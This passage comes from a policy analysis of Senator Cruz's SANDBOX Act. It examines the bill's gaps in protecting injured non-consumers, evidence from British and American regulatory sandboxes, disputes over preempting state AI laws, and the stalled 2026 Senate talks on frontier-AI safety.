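Many of those people would not be the company's customers. The bill requires agencies to consider harm to any human when they assess health and safety risks. But once the product is in use, the duty to report injuries within 72 hours covers harm to "a consumer", a word the bill does not define. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car or a worker injured by a factory robot may not count as one. The clause that preserves existing lawsuits also mentions only consumers. Other injured people could probably still sue, because the bill leaves all law outside the waiver unchanged, but Congress could remove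 the doubt by replacing "consumer" with "person".

The critics have a strong case that the waivers could last too long. Nabil, citing the law professor Hilary Allen, says that most financial sandboxes limit tests to between six months and two years, and he recommends one to two years for AI. A longer period would make companies more willing to invest, since few will spend heavily on a product that may become illegal in two years. But if a two-year trial shows that a rule is unnecessary, the agency should change it for everyone. Renewals make most sense while the agency is making that change, but the bill does not require the agency to start.

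Small trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. If 3,000 people use a product and none is seriously injured, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, ten million users would suffer about 10,000 serious injuries. It is therefore easier for a trial to show that an application form is unnecessary than to show that a safety rule is.

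To find out whether the safeguards worked, the government would need injury and loss rates for products under a waiver and for similar products that still followed the rule. The companies' reports would supply the figures for the products under a waiver, but no one would have to check that those reports were complete or collect the same figures for the other products.

### What existing sandboxes have achieved

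The best evidence comes from the British Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) sandbox for financial technology companies, and most of it concerns fundraising. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) compared companies that entered the sandbox with similar ones that did not. Because companies entered at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of entry from market trends. After entry, companies raised about 15 percent more capital, and their probability of raising capital rose by 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

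The earlier working paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), covers funding from 2014 to 2019 and suggests why entry helped. Smaller and younger companies gained most, and more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors, who would have known least about them. Companies gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the FCA's guidance on how to comply. Cruz's bill lets the Director help with applications but otherwise concentrates on relaxing rules.

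*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found less evidence that the sandbox helped participants. The study took the 111 companies that entered between 2016 and 2019 and matched those with enough data to others of the same age and industry, leaving 46 pairs for comparing company accounts and 38 for comparing fundraising. Sandbox companies did better than their matches, but the study found no significant improvement after they entered, so the FCA may simply have admitted stronger companies. With only 38 fundraising pairs, though, the study could easily have missed a gain as large as the one Cornelli and colleagues found.

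Hellmann and colleagues did find benefits for other companies. After one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and raised more money. The researchers suggest competitors could copy whatever arrangement the regulator had accepted. This would answer part of Nabil's complaint about privilege, but an industry that was already growing could have attracted both the sandbox company and its rivals. Neither study measured harm to customers, which is the main point in dispute over Cruz's bill.

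American sandboxes have often lacked participants. Nabil counts at least ten states with financial sandboxes, several of which had admitted nobody by late 2021. Arizona's had admitted 11 companies and Hawaii's 16, while Britain's had admitted more than 100 and Hong Kong's more than 200. A state sandbox cannot waive federal financial rules, which may have made it less attractive to companies. If so, a federal programme could attract more of them.

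In August 2020, Utah's supreme court opened a sandbox for legal services that admitted 31 companies within a year. The sandbox let businesses not owned by lawyers help people with tasks such as completing immigration and marriage forms. Nabil credits its clear eligibility rules and the regulators' continued involvement. The number of companies is evidence of demand, but it doesn't measure the quality of the advice customers received. Utah's later programmes for all industries and for AI are closer in scope to Cruz's bill. But Nabil wrote in October 2025 that it was still unclear whether the states' AI sandboxes would attract companies or lead to better rules.

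The British sandbox and Utah's legal one each covered a single field under a body responsible for that field, so their successes support Nabil's sector-by-sector design more than Cruz's central one. Nabil also notes that the bill lists jobs, growth and innovation as its purposes, but not learning which rules work. He considers its annual route through Congress too slow and political to turn lessons into reforms, while the joint letter objects that it is too fast.

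A more informative trial would approve a group of similar companies, choose at random which could start first, and compare the outcomes for their customers and for bystanders. Its organisers would also record which rules the agency later changed for everyone. The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to create or join an AI sandbox, so Europe may produce some of this evidence before the United States does.

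## How the agenda relates to overriding state AI laws

In the third part of his framework, Cruz asks Congress to override state AI laws, but the SANDBOX Act would leave them all in force. The CHRO Association's *SANDBOX Act proposed to advance AI innovation*, written for employers, warns that leaving the state laws in force could undercut the bill's aim of speeding up AI.

A waiver under the bill can cover only federal rules, and the U.S. Senate text says that the programme does not affect "any other provision of law" outside a waiver. Some of the bill's opponents overlook this limit, including the AI Now Institute, whose *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* says that such bills "function as a moratorium" by stopping states from passing and enforcing their own laws. A company might still argue in court that a state law frustrates the purpose of its waiver, but the Senate text's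 clause would make that argument hard to win.

The bill's effect on state law is less clear where a federal rule already displaces it. Under federal car safety law, for example, a state may not set a different standard for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard already governs. A carmaker that obtained a waiver of the federal standard could argue that the standard was still formally in effect and still barred states from setting a different one. If that argument succeeded, neither a federal nor a state standard would apply to that aspect of the car's performance. The bill does not address this possibility.

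### Working with state sandboxes

The bill's clause on state sandboxes covers shared information and joint applications. It would also require the Director to coordinate reviews where federal and state authority overlap, and to try to harmonise testing methods "whenever feasible".

Suppose a federal rule and a state licensing rule both prevented a company from offering an AI health service in Utah. The company could ask for relief from both in one application. The federal agency would decide about the federal rule, and Utah would decide about its own rule. Utah could refuse, or allow a shorter trial than the federal agency had, because the clause puts duties only on the Director. In a state without a sandbox, the company could get relief only from the federal rule.

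The clause makes sense only if state law continues to bind companies. If Congress later preempted most state AI laws, companies would have much less need for the state's half of a joint application.

### Is the sandbox a step towards preemption?

Kraus, writing in Lawfare, calls the SANDBOX Act the first step towards a vision that includes cutting state laws as well as federal ones. The Center for American Progress (2025) also links the sandbox to the moratorium, noting that Cruz put both in his framework and pledged to reintroduce the moratorium. Erwin, who supports Cruz, calls preemption "arguably the most critical priority" that Cruz and Trump share.

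They are right about Cruz's intentions, but the act would do little to bring about preemption. It would give the federal government no new authority over state law, and its fast track for repeal covers only federal rules. Cruz told the September 2025 hearing that the bill "fine-tunes federal regulation for AI use", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Judging by its text alone, the act is a separate measure that Congress could pass without overriding state laws.

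Cruz's two proposals would matter more together. At present, a state can protect its residents when a federal agency waives a rule, and federal rules still apply where a state has no law. If Congress adopted both proposals, a company could avoid the federal rule through a waiver and the state rule through preemption, though federal statutes and some private lawsuits would remain.

Congress could also combine sandboxes and preemption in one bargain. The White House came closest to this in March 2026, when it recommended both. By September 2026, Cruz was negotiating a different bargain, in which states would lose some of their power over AI and the largest AI developers would accept new safety duties in return. None of the reported terms involved waivers.

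### The argument over one national standard

Cruz argued for preemption at an Axios summit in September 2025. According to PolitiQuote's automatic transcript, *There is no way for AI to develop reasonably*, he said that the United States has "a national marketplace" and cannot beat China with "50 contradictory standards in 50 states". He added that cities would write rules too, and asked whether his audience wanted California's governor, the mayor of Los Angeles and New York's Zohran Mamdani to govern AI across the country.

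A company can usually comply with differing state AI laws at the same time. If one state requires a developer to publish a safety plan and another requires it to report accidents, the developer can do both. Contradictory standards would be a serious problem, because a company could not obey one state's law without breaking another's. In autumn 2025, Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* identified only New York and Michigan as following California with broad AI legislation, and New York's bill overlapped with California's rules. More states could have followed, and even compatible laws cost money to track.

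Cruz's complaint about California's governor points to a better argument for overriding state AI laws. Building a separate AI model for each state is expensive, so a developer may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. California's government would then in effect set policy for Texans, who cannot vote it out. The usual reply is that California regulates only what companies do in California, and that companies choose whether to follow the same practices elsewhere.

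State officials in both parties reject preemption for a more practical reason, that Congress has not provided a replacement for state laws. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general urged Congress to leave states free to respond to harms such as AI scams and chatbots' dangerous conversations with children. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, called stripping states of this power a subsidy to big technology companies. Conservatives like DeSantis also see state power as protection against companies they accuse of censoring them.

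Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, is open to a national standard. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), she opposes preemption if that standard is too weak, and has called for independent testing and "real safeguards for the American people".

Cantwell's position leaves room for a deal, but Congress would have to decide whether its standard was a floor or a ceiling. A floor would set minimum protections nationwide and let states go further. That would help people in states with no AI law but would not give companies the single set of rules Cruz wants. A ceiling would give companies uniform rules but stop states from responding if the federal standard proved inadequate. A ceiling's scope matters as much as its strength. If Congress regulated only catastrophic risks but preempted every state AI law, for example, people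 could lose state protections against discrimination without gaining federal ones.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Cruz began trying to revive the moratorium almost as soon as he published the framework. *State AI law moratorium proposal 'not at all dead'* (Whitford, 2025) reported on 16 September 2025 that Cruz said the idea was still alive. Two days later, Axios (2025) reported that he did not yet know which bill he could add it to. A separate bill would probably have needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so supporters looked for legislation that Congress could hardly refuse to pass.

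Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried to do so through the annual defence authorisation bill. Trump called in November for a single federal standard, and the White House negotiated the wording with members of both chambers. Cruz was no longer leading the effort. "It is the White House that is driving", he said in Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*. In the same article, John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, called the proposal "controversial" and said negotiators were looking for a version that "preserves states' rights". The negotiators did not find one in time, and the final defence bill left preemption out.

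The budget rules were not the only obstacle to preemption, since supporters failed a second time with the defence bill, which was free of those rules. The Center for American Progress, which opposes a moratorium, had blamed the first failure on the awkward form that the budget rules forced on the proposal. The defence bill brought its own difficulty, however, because it needed Democratic votes.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, with Cruz beside him. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states that had them. Cruz had tried to use the same broadband programme to enforce the moratorium.

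An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade judges that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law. Trump therefore also ordered his advisers to draft legislation for Congress. He told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure, or state governments' own use of AI.

Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and adopt a minimally burdensome national standard, while preserving some state authority. The White House also asked Congress to establish regulatory sandboxes. This supported the idea behind Cruz's bill but left open whether OSTP should be able to overrule other agencies.

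The recommendations did not produce a majority. When Raw Story asked Cruz about preemption in 2026, he called it an important priority of the president's and added, "We'll see where the votes are in Congress" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

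### The talks with Thune and Klobuchar

Cruz had scheduled a markup, a committee meeting to amend and vote on bills, before the Senate's August 2026 recess. He cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. By September he was negotiating an AI safety bill with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who had written the Take It Down Act with him. Roll Call reported that the new bill built on one Thune and Klobuchar had gotten through committee in the previous Congress.

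The senators published no text, but Reuters obtained the main terms from two Senate aides and other people close to the talks. According to Stan (2026), who relays these terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would impose a duty of care on companies with the most advanced models, such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but it is unclear from the reported terms which ones.

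Cruz said he was working with the other two senators on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. His framework from a year earlier had covered scams and sexual deepfakes but had not mentioned such risks.

The power to block models would be an even larger change. In September 2025, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz blamed Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach" for killing its technology industry. Prior approval bars a company from selling a product until officials approve it, whereas the reported Senate terms would let a company release a model unless officials blocked it. The difference could become small in practice if every advanced model had to pass a government test before release, because developers would then effectively be waiting for permission.

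This helps explain why the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. A company that tested its own models could move faster and keep its secrets, but the government would have to rely largely on the company's evidence when deciding whether to block a model, which would be a weak basis for a decision about catastrophic risk.

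Even so, Cruz had not entirely abandoned light-touch regulation. The reported duties would fall on a handful of companies, while most businesses that use AI would face no new federal rules and might avoid state ones. The sandbox could still relax existing rules for those businesses. Cruz may not have accepted every reported term, since the extent of the government's power was still under discussion. Preemption is the clearest link between his position in 2025 and the talks in 2026, though by then he appeared willing to consider new federal duties in exchange for it.

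The talks lost momentum quickly. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* described a dispute over how far the bill should go. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the November election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He said he was frustrated by the delay and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

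The same day, Cruz objected to a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to create an AI Safety Board. He was willing to negotiate over federal safety powers, but not to accept any safety bill that a Democrat put forward.

Cruz also had trouble within his own party. Roll Call reported in mid-September that Trump had dismissed the alarm over AI as a "hoax", and that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, thought AI companies could regulate themselves. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not see a proposal ready for a vote. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations, although she had given feedback earlier. An agreement among the three senators would therefore still have needed support from Trump, the House leadership and Cantwell.

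### Prospects in the new Congress

Cruz's talks had not produced a public bill by early December 2026. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. None came from those talks, and none would preempt stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

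Despite this difference, the proposals overlap with the terms Cruz was discussing. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | State laws | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Thune–Klobuchar talks, as reported in September | Congress would override them, to an unclear extent | In dispute | Government could block certain unsafe models |
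| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Stronger laws remain | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary could block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Stronger laws remain | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Stronger laws remain | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision of the proposal she had drafted with Obernolte, no longer preempts stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

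*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The majority party chairs the Senate's committees, so Cruz will lose his power to decide which bills the Commerce Committee considers. Cantwell, who chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025, is the obvious successor, though her party must still formally choose the chair.

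This Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Unless Congress passes the SANDBOX Act in its last weeks, Cruz will have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the committee will have to start again. He can reintroduce it from the minority, but he cannot make a Democratic chair give it a hearing. The bill has no recorded cosponsors and faces organised opposition, so its prospects are poor in its present form. A narrower version that left the final decisions to agencies would have a better chance.

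Preemption has somewhat better prospects because each party can obstruct the other. Democrats can keep a weak national standard from reaching a floor vote, while Senate Republicans can filibuster a strict one. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, adds that any bill must survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a chance to pass a modest law that addresses the main concerns about AI without hindering innovation.

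The veto may be less predictable than Londono suggests. Trump publicly opposes new rules, but Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise his administration's current approach. If so, Trump might accept federal control over the most advanced models in return for limits on state laws. But Democrats now have bills that offer federal control without those limits, so Cruz would need to give them a reason to accept the limits.
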